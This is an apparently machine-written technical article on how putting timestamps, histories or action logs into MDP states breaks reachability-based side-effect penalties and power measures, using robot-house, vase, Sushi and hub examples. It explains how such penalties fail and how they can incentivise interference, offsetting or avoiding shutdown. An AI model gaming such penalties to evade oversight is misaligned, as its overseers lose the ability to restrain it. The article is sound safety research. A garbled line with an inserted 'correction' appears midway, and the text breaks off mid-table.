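# Time- and history-augmented states and reachability-based measures of power

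## What it means to add time or history to a state

A reachability-based measure of power quantifies how much an agent could still do from its current state. It may depend on how many states the agent can reach, how reliably and quickly it can reach each one, or how well it could do from there. AI safety researchers use these measures to penalise side effects and to study whether most goals favour the same behaviour, such as keeping options open. The measures require a model of the environment, and whoever builds it must decide what a state contains. If a state includes the time or a full record of the past, the agent can never return to a state it has left. Many of the measures then become constant or reverse their rankings, even though the environment itself has not changed.

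### States, actions and the state graph

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function that scores what happens. At each time step the agent receives the state and selects an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loop as central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A measure of power should not depend on one goal, so theorists often drop the reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls the result a rewardless MDP, with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action.

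A robot is in a house with three rooms in a row: kitchen, hall and cellar. In every room it has two actions, left and right. From the hall, left leads to the kitchen and right leads to the cellar, whose door locks behind the robot. From the kitchen, right leads back to the hall, while left runs into a wall and leaves the robot in the kitchen. In the cellar, both actions leave the robot where it is.

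The state graph has one node per room and one arrow per possible move. Arrows run both ways between the kitchen and the hall, a single arrow runs from the hall to the cellar, and the kitchen and the cellar each have an arrow to themselves. The cellar is what Turner and colleagues call a terminal state, because every action there leads back to it.

The house has the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This property is easy to break. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pass from a corridor into a cyan room only if it has already been in the room with the key. Otherwise it stays in the corridor. If the state is just the agent's position, the same action in the same state can have different results. The property holds again if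 the state also includes whether the agent has visited the key room.

### Why modellers put more into the state

Deadlines are one reason to add time to a state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 on every step, and the episode ends after T steps. The best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent that sees only "A" cannot carry out this plan because A looks the same at every step, so the best it can do (for T above 1) is never to jump.

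Such an agent also misjudges how its environment behaves. If it stays in its starting state for the whole episode, that state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if it always leaves at once, the state seems never to end the episode. Pardo and colleagues therefore add the remaining time to the agent's input, which improved the performance and stability of a standard learning algorithm on a set of simulated control tasks. One simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward as time ran out to gain a little distance.

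Pardo and colleagues argue for adding a clock to the state, but only when the task has a real deadline. Often the task has no deadline, and the time limit is only a training convenience. In that case they leave the clock out and have the learner value the last state of an episode as if the episode had continued. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the hopping robot kept hopping for at least a million steps.

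Hidden variables are another reason to add history to a state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes the T-Maze, a classic memory test in which the agent learns on the first square whether the reward lies up or down at the far junction. No later observation repeats this information, so an agent whose state is only its latest observation has to guess which way to turn. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1.

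Rewards can also depend on what happened earlier. In the Coffee task of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the agent earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. Its position on the grid is not enough to determine whether reaching the office earns the reward, because that depends on whether it went to the coffee machine first.

A crude way to close all these gaps is to keep the entire history in the state. Wang and Li (2025) do this in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, leaving the action set unchanged, which turns any non-Markovian decision process into a Markovian one. This method always works, but it usually keeps far more than the task needs. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) models robot tasks as sequences of sub-goals, and it starts from states that include the full history but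 immediately compresses that history to one bit per sub-goal. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) points out that the present board is enough of a state for chess against a fixed opponent.

Papers sometimes add time or history to a state for convenience. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) assumes a state space in layers, with no loops, "for technical convenience and without loss of generality". That is reasonable when studying how fast an algorithm learns, but it matters when counting the states an agent can reach, because the assumption changes the set of states being counted.

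### Three augmentations

The timestamp replaces each state s by the pair (s, t), where t is the number of steps so far. The transition rule carries over with the clock moved on by one:

T′((s′, t + 1) | (s, t), a) = T(s′ | s, a)

Wang and Li use the same conversion for processes whose rules change over time. With a horizon of H steps, the conversion makes H copies of every ordinary state. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) states as a lemma that the converted process has H times as many states and the same number of actions.

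The timestamped graph has one layer per time step, and every arrow runs from one layer to the next. It has no cycles, but paths can still meet. A robot that starts in the hall and goes left, right, left is in the kitchen at step 3. A robot that starts in the hall and goes left three times, spending the last two steps against the wall, is also in the kitchen at step 3. Both end in the state (kitchen, 3). Game programmers call these meeting points transpositions, which *Learning to Play* (2026) defines as identical board positions that different move sequences can reach.

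A state history replaces s with the whole sequence of states so far, (s₀, s₁, …, sₜ), and each step appends one entry. Paths that have separated cannot meet again, because deleting the last entry of a history leaves exactly one history. Every node except the root therefore has exactly one parent, and the graph is a tree. The tree branches only where actions lead to different next states. In the cellar, both actions append "cellar", so the tree continues from there as a single path.

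With an action log, each augmented state consists of the present state and every action taken so far, (sₜ; a₀, …, aₜ₋₁). In the cellar, left and right still do nothing to the robot, but they now lead to different augmented states because one log ends in "left" and the other in "right". Every node has as many children as there are actions, and no two paths meet, so the graph is a regular tree. This requires deterministic transitions and the same action set in every state. If transitions involve chance, two runs with identical actions can diverge and later reach the same room, where their logs are the same and the paths merge. To get a tree again, the modeller also has to record the outcomes.

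Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls a process history-injective when each state identifies the one history of states and actions that led to it. Whether a process has this property depends on how its states are represented, not on whether the world is random. A robot arm's joint angles don't identify its history, because many motions end in the same pose. But when researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, they usually define the state in a way that makes the process history-injective. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), for instance, the state is the prompt followed by every token generated so far, and each action appends one more token. The state is therefore an action log, and the possible histories form a tree with one branch at each node for every token in the vocabulary.

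For the robot that starts in the hall, the three constructions give these numbers of possible states at each step:

| What the state contains | Shape of the graph | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and time | Layers; paths can meet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All rooms so far | Tree; single line once in the cellar | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 144 |
| Room and action log | Regular tree; two branches everywhere | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |

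The house has three rooms throughout.

### No augmented state can recur

The proof is short. Let ℓ be the timestamp, the length of the history or the length of the log.
Every transition raises ℓ by exactly 1, so after k ≥ 1 steps ℓ is larger by k and the state cannot be the same one. ∎

A state that includes the time or the full history never recurs, whatever the agent does and whether or not the world is deterministic. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019) use this as a standard tool in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, where they make any MDP acyclic by encoding a step counter into its states. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) points out that no history ever repeats, so a learner cannot estimate anything by counting how often it has visited one.

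Adding a clock increases the number of states. *Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) notes that a finite MDP cannot be acyclic unless it has dead ends. A clock that runs for ever therefore needs infinitely many states, and the finite definition of a rewardless MDP no longer covers the result. With a horizon the model stays finite, but the last layer still needs a successor, so modellers typically add one final state that leads only to itself. That state is the one exception to the proof, because the clock does not run in it.

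None of these additions changes the house. The robot still has the same two actions in every room, and any sequence of them takes it through the same rooms in the same order. Removing the added part of each state recovers the original model from any of the three augmented ones. Values also stay the same for goals that concern only the rooms. Hutter proves that when a map from histories to states yields an MDP, a history and the state it maps to have the same best achievable value and the same optimal action.

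Adding timestamps to states enlarges the set of policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) that count as memoryless. A memoryless policy over timestamped states can make a robot turn left in the kitchen at step 1 and right at step 3, while one over rooms alone must choose the same action both times. Timestamps therefore act as extra memory, but they don't help when the task is only to reach a given room, because the best next move depends only on where the robot is.

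### Reachability, and why it might measure power

Turner and colleagues take from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint can pursue very few. If goals concern which state the world ends up in, an agent can achieve one only if it can reach that state. The robot can achieve a goal about any of the three rooms from the hall, but once in the cellar it can achieve only the goal of being there. Reachability requires only the transition rule, but it is a rough proxy for power because two agents may both be able to reach a state and do very differently on the way.

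Krishna­kovna|

[Correction: the broken marker line just above is a typing slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the definition in general use. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. If the agent never arrives, γ^N counts as 0. The same quantity follows from a recursion: R(y; y) = 1, and for any other x, R(x; y) is γ times the average reachability of y from the next state, under the best action.

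In the house, R(hall; kitchen) = γ, R(kitchen; cellar) = γ², and R(cellar; hall) = 0. R is lower when a move can fail. If a door opened on only half of all attempts, the recursion would give R = γ(½ + ½R), so R = γ/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.82, compared with 0.9 for a door that always opens.

When γ = 1, speed no longer matters, and Krakovna and colleagues show that reachability reduces to the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the state. The sticking door then scores 1. This undiscounted form separates what the agent can undo from what it cannot. Penalties such as relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states, can use either the discounted or the undiscounted form.

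Both forms also use the state exactly as the modeller defined it. In the plain model, R(kitchen; hall) = γ because the robot can walk back to the hall in one step. With timestamps, the robot started in (hall, 0) and walking back brings it to (hall, 2), so R((kitchen, 1); (hall, 0)) = 0 for every value of γ.

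## Reversibility and side-effect penalties when the state carries a clock

A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent disturbs its environment more than its task requires. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on its shortest path. Several of these penalties use reachability to measure the disturbance. If the state includes a clock, no state can recur, so such a penalty may treat a harmless walk to the kitchen and back as permanent damage, depending on which states it compares.

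### Three measures and three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues divide a side-effect penalty into a baseline state s′ₜ and a measure d of how far the present state sₜ deviates from it. At every step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
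- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing on its last step only.

All three cause some trouble. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop anyone else from changing anything, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that such a baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere, but it can reward an agent for undoing its own work, which is called offsetting. For example, an agent that has earned its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

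The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the broken vase is part of the baseline by the time the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts. They simulate the future in which the agent does nothing from now on, once from the present state and once from the baseline, and compare the two.

The simplest measure of deviation is unreachability:

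d_UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

It is 0 when the agent is in the baseline state and 1 when the agent can never get there. Relative reachability looks at every state s instead of only the baseline, and averages the losses:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The attainable utility measure replaces states with a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions:

d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

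Here V_r(s) is the highest discounted total of reward r that the agent could collect from s. The penalty usually applies to gains in this value as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids being switched off gains attainable utility, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Unreachability stops measuring reversibility

These penalties need an action that does nothing, so suppose the robot in the three-room house can also wait. It starts in the hall, and γ = 0.9. In the plain model, stepping into the kitchen gives an unreachability of 1 − γ = 0.1, because the hall is one step away. Stepping into the cellar gives an unreachability of 1, because the door locks and the robot can't return to the hall.

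With timestamps and the starting-state baseline, the target is (hall, 0), so the penalty is 1 from the first step onwards, whether the robot moves or waits. If the episode has a fixed length, this constant penalty doesn't affect the robot's decisions. If the robot can end the episode early, it has a reason to hurry, because each extra step adds to the total penalty.

The inaction baseline moves with the clock, so at step t the target is (hall, t). This doesn't fix the penalty, because a robot in the kitchen at step t can't reach the hall before step t + 1. So R((kitchen, t); (hall, t)) = 0 and the penalty is 1, the same as in the cellar. Unreachability with timestamps is therefore 0 if the world is exactly as it would have been under inaction and 1 otherwise, whether or not the robot could put things back.

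The robot can still get a penalty of 0 by actually going back, because (hall, 2) is the same state however the robot got there. If the state includes a room history or an action log, going back no longer brings the penalty to 0, because once two paths differ, they never lead to the same state.

This table gives the total unreachability penalty over ten steps for three plans, without rollouts:

| State and baseline | Wait throughout | Kitchen, back to the hall, then wait | Cellar, then wait |
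|---|---|---|---|
| Room only, starting state | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Room only, inaction | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Room only, stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Room and time, starting state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Room and time, inaction | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Room and time, stepwise inaction | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| History or action log, starting state | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| History or action log, inaction | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| History or action log, stepwise inaction | 0 | 2 | 1 |

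The stepwise rows are the worst because the clock reverses their ranking. In the plain model, the penalty for the robot's trip to the kitchen is a fifth of the penalty for locking itself in the cellar. With a clock, it is twice as large, because the penalty just counts moves that differ from waiting. The trip takes two such moves and locking itself in the cellar takes one, so the robot is penalized more for two careful moves than for a single drastic one.

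Rollouts don't restore the penalty's sensitivity to reversibility either. With timestamps, the penalty becomes the discounted share of future moments at which the two simulated futures differ. If an action makes a difference that disappears by itself after m steps, the penalty is 1 − γᵐ. This is a reasonable measure of how long an effect lasts if nobody intervenes. But the kitchen and the cellar still both score 1, because a robot that waits in the kitchen stays there.

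Adding the clock also brings back offsetting in a case where it doesn't occur in the plain model. In Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt experiment, the undiscounted unreachability penalty with the inaction baseline did not make the agent put the vase back, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. With timestamps, the penalty would be 1 at every step until the vase was broken and the agent was back where inaction would have left it, which would give the agent a reason to break the vase.

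Chance adds a further problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The baseline should be what this particular person was going to do, not an average or a separate random sample. Timestamps make this more pressing, because any chance difference between the real world and the simulated one gives a penalty of 1, even if the agent never moved. The paper suggests using the same random seed for both, but says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

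### The Sushi gridworld

A modeller can run into this problem without adding a timestamp. Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi gridworld in 2018 to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the sushi alone.

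They trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a separate value estimate for each state and action, for 10,000 episodes under each penalty. They tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, then averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi off the belt.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to interfere and usually did not. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led to interference and a score of 0. The unreachability penalty with the same baseline did not lead to interference. The starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1, and Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent behaved much as it did with no penalty.

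Their summary of the experiment lists unreachability as passing, but it passed because the measure didn't respond to what the agent did. Krakovna explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the agent can't restore the original arrangement even if it pushes the sushi off the belt, "so that measure is just constant". She called this an artefact of the gridworld, which was supposed to show that reversibility penalties cause interference. The belt acts as a clock here, although the designers didn't add one to the state.

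A penalty stuck at its maximum also fails to prevent damage. The 2020 paper tested a reward for being able to return to the starting state, which is unreachability with the sign changed. In one set of puzzles, the agent had to collect coins, which vanish when collected, and could take shortcuts by pushing boxes into positions from which it could not retrieve them. Collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable, so later side effects could not reduce the reward any further. The agent caused 2 side effects per episode in the puzzle with two boxes and 3 in the puzzle with three, as many as an agent with no such reward. A timestamp also makes the starting state unreachable, but it does so at step 1 and in every environment. Networks that learn to judge reversibility from observations can have the same problem if those observations include a clock.

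### Relative reachability survives a clock

Relative reachability does better because it also counts future states, which the clock doesn't put out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that an agent can break but not mend, so there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the baseline is that both are intact, breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable (both intact, and only the second broken), so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 1/2. Breaking both makes three states unreachable, and the penalty is 3/4.

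Now add a clock, and suppose that K steps remain. From the baseline, the agent can have both vases intact now. At each of the K later steps it can still have both intact, only the first broken or only the second broken. If the agent has just broken the first vase, it has lost the state "both intact, now", plus two states at every later step:

loss with one vase broken = 1 + 2K

loss with both vases broken = 1 + 3K

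The order holds whenever any time remains. The same calculation works for the house. With the inaction baseline and K steps left, a robot that has stepped into the kitchen has lost two timed states (it isn't in the hall now, and it can't be in the cellar one step from now), while a robot in the cellar has lost 1 + 2K, or 17 with eight steps left. So relative reachability still separates a reversible move from an irreversible one, which unreachability can't do. This depends on the robot being able to wait. If it had to keep moving, it could be one step out of phase with the baseline and miss timed states even though it could still reach every room.

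However, with a clock in the state, the penalty shrinks as the episode goes on. In an episode of ten steps, the two-vase example has 44 timed states, four for each of the moments 0 to 10. At step 2, the penalty is 17/44 (about 0.39) for breaking one vase and 25/44 (about 0.57) for having both broken. At the last step, both penalties are 1/44. With the stepwise baseline, an agent that has to break a vase therefore does best to wait until the end, while in the plain model the penalty is the same at any time. The shrinking penalty makes sense if the world really ends with the episode, but not if the time limit is only a training convenience, in the sense that Pardo and colleagues describe.

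Discounting handles the case where the clock never stops. Reaching a state k steps ahead always takes exactly k steps, so each lost state at that distance adds γᵏ to the total loss. For γ = 0.9, the total loss for one vase is 1 + 2(γ + γ² + …) = 19, and for both vases it is 28. We can no longer divide by the number of timed states, which is infinite, but the totals are finite and in the right order.

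With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability gains an extra term for all the past moments the agent can no longer visit. This term grows with time and is the same whatever the agent did. The rest of the measure still depends on what happens, and it still gives the agent an unwanted incentive to take the sushi.

### An action log destroys it

Suppose the state of the two-vase world includes every action so far. The agent can always wait, hit the first vase or hit the second, though hitting a broken vase again has no effect on the vase. The state graph is then a regular tree with three branches at every node.

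If the agent has done anything other than the baseline action, its present log and the baseline log sit on different branches and have no later log in common. Wherever R(s′ₜ; s) is above 0, R(sₜ; s) is therefore 0, and the sum in the definition becomes

Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0) = Σₛ R(s′ₜ; s)

The right-hand side doesn't contain sₜ, so the penalty depends only on the baseline and on whether the agent departed from it. With three actions and eight steps left, an agent that departed has lost 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁸ = 9,841 logs. The loss is the same whether it broke one vase, broke both, or hit a vase that was already in pieces.

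With an action log, the starting-state baseline also gives every plan the same loss, because the number of logs the agent can still reach depends only on how many steps remain. If the history records rooms but not actions, its tree doesn't branch in the cellar, so the starting-state baseline still counts the cellar as the greater loss. With the inaction baseline, the formula above applies and the difference disappears.

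The failure here comes from requiring states to match exactly. Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that gives credit for reaching similar states, but it helps only if the similarity measure excludes the log.

### The future-tasks version

The 2020 paper reaches nearly the same measure from a different starting point. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. The agent imagines a future task i that follows its current one, which is to reach a goal state gᵢ drawn at random from all states. If this takes n steps, the task is worth γⁿ. Unreachability of the starting state is the special case where the only possible future task is to return to that state.

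On its own, this reward encourages interference, because a person who eats the sushi removes every future task that involves sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have reached the goal. If the reference agent needs n′ steps, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′), which is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The shortfall from what the reference agent could have earned alone is

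γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

This is the relative reachability loss for that state. The two methods therefore create the same incentives in deterministic environments. In a rerun of Sushi, the future-tasks agent interfered in every episode when it had no reference agent and in no episodes when it had one.

By the same equivalence, the future-tasks reward still works when states include timestamps, but it fails in a worse way when they include an action log. Once the agent first departs from the baseline, it and the reference agent can no longer reach any of the same logs, so every future task is worth 0. The reference agent started at the beginning of the episode and never rejoins the agent, so the reward stays at 0 permanently and gives the agent no further reason to avoid side effects.

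The paper prefers a baseline that runs from the start to the stepwise one. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door and the broken vase become the default as soon as the agent has stepped outside, so nothing rewards closing the door. A baseline that runs from the start does reward it. But that advantage depends on the agent being able to return to something like the baseline, which is possible when the state includes a timestamp but not when it includes the full history.

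### When attainable utility escapes

Naiff and Goel observe in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that unreachability with the stepwise baseline resembles attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, except that the reward changes at every step. If the state includes a clock, that reward is for being in a particular state at the present moment, so an agent that isn't already there can't earn it. Attainable utility itself uses a fixed set of rewards, and the designer can choose ones that don't depend on the clock.

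For example, suppose there is one auxiliary reward for each room of the house, worth 1 for every step the robot spends there. With γ = 0.9, a robot in the hall can collect a discounted total of 10 for the hall, or 9 for either of the other rooms. If it steps into the kitchen, the values for the hall, kitchen and cellar change by 1, 1 and 0.9, an average of about 0.97. If it steps into the cellar, they change by 10, 9 and 1, an average of about 6.7. Adding timestamps, histories or action logs to the state changes none of these numbers, because the reward the robot can still collect depends only on which room it is in. With a deadline, the values also depend on the time left, but the robot and its inaction baseline have the same time left.

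Now suppose the state includes an action log, and the designer gives each completed log an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (an IID reward). The robot has three actions and one step remaining after the present one. After any action, the attainable value is the best of three draws, and the baseline's value is the best of three other draws from the same distribution. The expected gap between them is 3/14, or about 0.21, whether the robot has stepped into the kitchen or locked itself in the cellar.

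A small set of auxiliary rewards will make some actions look worse than others by chance. These differences average out in a large set, so every action except waiting gets the same penalty. Such a penalty can make an agent less active, but it gives the agent no reason to pick the gentler of two actions once it has decided to act. Timestamps alone are less harmful, even with IID rewards, because different paths can rejoin. The kitchen and the hall lead to many of the same timed states, so they share many reward draws.

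Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable utility and relative reachability coincide when each state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided that the agent can't reach the same state twice in an episode. Both measures must also treat gains alike. The agent can revisit states in the plain house. Adding a clock makes that impossible, so attainable utility with these rewards is affected in the same ways as relative reachability, including the collapse under an action log.

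Random rewards worked well in the experiments that made this measure known. Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small gridworlds, using 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards by default, and found that as few as five were enough. With a planning agent and the stepwise baseline, the penalty produced the best outcome in all five worlds. A version with the starting-state baseline failed in two, in one case because the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The rewards were defined over gridworld states, and episodes had a limit of 20 steps that the agent could not observe. The result is therefore good evidence that random rewards can capture side effects when the state is compact, but it provides no evidence about random rewards over histories.

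### Does attainable utility need a measure of similarity?

Turner first proposed the measure in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he defines utilities over sequences of actions and observations instead of world states. He argues that relative reachability would need "a sensible world state representation and a perfect distance metric" to work at scale. He says his own measure needs neither and lists it as "representation-agnostic".

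This is right about the formula, since d_AU never compares two states directly. His complaint about relative reachability is also fair, because exact matching of states fails once they contain irrelevant detail. But the designer still decides which differences count by choosing the auxiliary rewards, such as rewards about rooms or vases, just as they would by choosing a metric. If no reward in the set distinguishes two histories, the penalty doesn't either. If the rewards distinguish between all histories at random, the penalty is as uninformative as relative reachability on a tree.

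Turner anticipated part of this. In his post, he considers the set of all computable utility functions and acknowledges that it includes weird ones that jump from one value to another in response to one specific history. He gives two reasons why they should do little harm. First, the utilities score only the history after the agent's plan ends. Second, he scales the penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, which should incur the same arbitrary penalty as any other action.

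The restriction to later history is the better of these defences. It makes the utilities independent of the agent's past actions. Two robots in the hall with different pasts then have the same possible futures and the same attainable values, while a robot in the cellar can only produce more observations of the cellar. That would fix the example with IID rewards, although it does so by leaving the old log out of the target. The scaling is less convincing. It can cancel the part of the penalty that all actions share, but if that part is the whole penalty, nothing is left to distinguish making a paperclip from causing a catastrophe. The post leaves open whether the measure gives "a reasonable ordering over impact magnitudes".

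In a later post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner adds a condition on the ontology, meaning the set of distinctions that the agent's model draws. Any ontology will do if it can represent what you care about and isn't ridiculous, as it would be if everything were a single state. This rules out states that are too coarse. A state that includes an action log is too detailed, but it meets the condition because it can represent everything anyone might care about. Turner is explaining why people find events impactful, and few of people's actual goals concern the exact sequence of somebody's past actions. When a designer chooses the rewards for a penalty, the condition has to apply to those rewards as well as to the ontology.

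The point still matters in practice because the measure is now used beyond gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If a scoring function gives unrelated scores to histories that differ only in their clock or log, adjusting the weight can make the agent more or less active, but it can't make the penalty distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones.

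## Option counts and empowerment: one world, four rankings

An option count measures an agent's power as the number of distinct states it can reach from its present state. Unlike the penalties in the previous section, it doesn't need a baseline. Adding a clock to the state doesn't change the ranking given by relative reachability, but it can reverse the ranking given by an option count.

### A corridor, a hub and an off state

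A robot must enter one of three places. It arrives at time 1 and the episode ends at time 10, so it has nine moves after arriving. It has the same four actions in every state.

- The corridor has ten states in a row. All four actions move the robot one state forward, so it passes through each state once.
- The hub has four states. Each action leads to its own one of the four from anywhere in the hub, so the robot can reach any of them in one step or stay where it is.
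- The off state never changes, whichever action the robot selects.

The robot's choices affect where it is only in the hub. The table shows how much it can reach from each place, counting its present state. The last two rows count complete histories and logs, which run to time 10.

| What the state contains | Corridor | Hub | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain state | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| State and time | 10 | 37 | 10 |
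| Complete state history | 1 | 262,144 | 1 |
| Complete action log | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |

A robot that maximises its option count would enter the corridor if its states are plain, and the hub if they include timestamps or state histories. If they include action logs, it would be indifferent between the hub and the off state.

### Where the numbers come from

Let Rₜ be the set of plain states the robot could be in at time t. Then

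plain count = |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀|

timestamped count = |R₁| + |R₂| + … + |R₁₀|

In the corridor, each Rₜ contains a single new state, so both formulas give 10. In the hub, R₁ contains one state and each of the other nine sets contains the same four, so the union has 4 members and the sum is 1 + 9 × 4 = 37. The clock reverses the ranking because the plain count includes every state the robot will pass through anyway in the corridor, but does not increase when the robot can choose again at every step in the hub.

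If the episode ends at time T, the plain counts are T for the corridor and 4 for the hub, while the timestamped counts are T and 4T − 3. The hub leads on the timestamped count from T = 2, but the corridor leads on the plain count only from T = 5, so the reversal first appears at T = 5.

This also happens without a deadline. Suppose the clock never stops, the robot stays at the end of the corridor once it gets there, and each state counts for its discounted reachability R, with γ = 0.9. The plain totals are then about 6.5 for the corridor, 3.7 for the hub and 1 for the off state. The timestamped totals are 10, 37 and 10, which happen to match those in the table.

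The timestamp also makes the corridor and the off state tie, because in both the robot has exactly one possible state at each time. This is arguably an improvement. The corridor scores higher on the plain count because a robot there achieves ten different goals of the form "visit this state at some point", but it achieves all ten whatever it does, so they are poor evidence of power. However, the timestamped count gives the off state a 10 just for the passing of time. Subtracting 1 for each time step leaves 0, 27 and 0, which is more sensible than either count alone.

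With state histories, the robot's choices multiply instead of adding up. The hub has 4⁹ = 262,144 complete histories, and the corridor and the off state have one each. The order is the same as with timestamps, but the hub's lead over the corridor grows from a factor of 3.7 to 262,144. Including unfinished histories doesn't change the order, since the hub then has 349,525 histories and the corridor and the off state have 10 each.

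The number of complete action logs is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of moves. The transition rule doesn't appear in that formula, so the count can't depend on what the actions do. Four actions and nine moves give 262,144 logs, even if none of the actions has any effect.

Adding much less than a full log to the state can have this effect. If the state contains the plain state, the time and only the latest action, four combinations of plain state and latest action are possible from every starting place at each of the nine later times. The count is therefore 37 for the corridor, the hub and the off state. If the state contains the latest action but no clock, the counts are 37, 5 and 5, so the hub ties with the off state.

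### Empowerment looks at one moment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it later perceives. The n-step version is

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s)

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence at random. I is the mutual information in bits. It is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, or H(S) − H(S | A). As *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains, the maximum describes what the agent could do, and an agent that seeks empowerment need not act that way. The usual version is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and doesn't react to what it sees on the way.

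In a deterministic world, the actions determine the final state, so H(S | A) = 0 and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). H(S) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ |Rₜ₊ₙ|, where Rₜ₊ₙ is the set of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

The word "exactly" matters. Empowerment doesn't add up states from different times, so the corridor gets no credit for its length. It also means that a timestamp changes nothing. An agent that starts at time t and takes n steps arrives at time t + n whatever it does, and attaching a constant to the final state can't change how much information the actions carry about it:

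I(Aⁿ; (Sₜ₊ₙ, t + n)) = I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

This holds in worlds with chance as well as in deterministic ones. For n = 9, the three places have these values in bits:

| What the state contains | Corridor | Hub | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain state | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| State and time | 0 | 2 | 0 |
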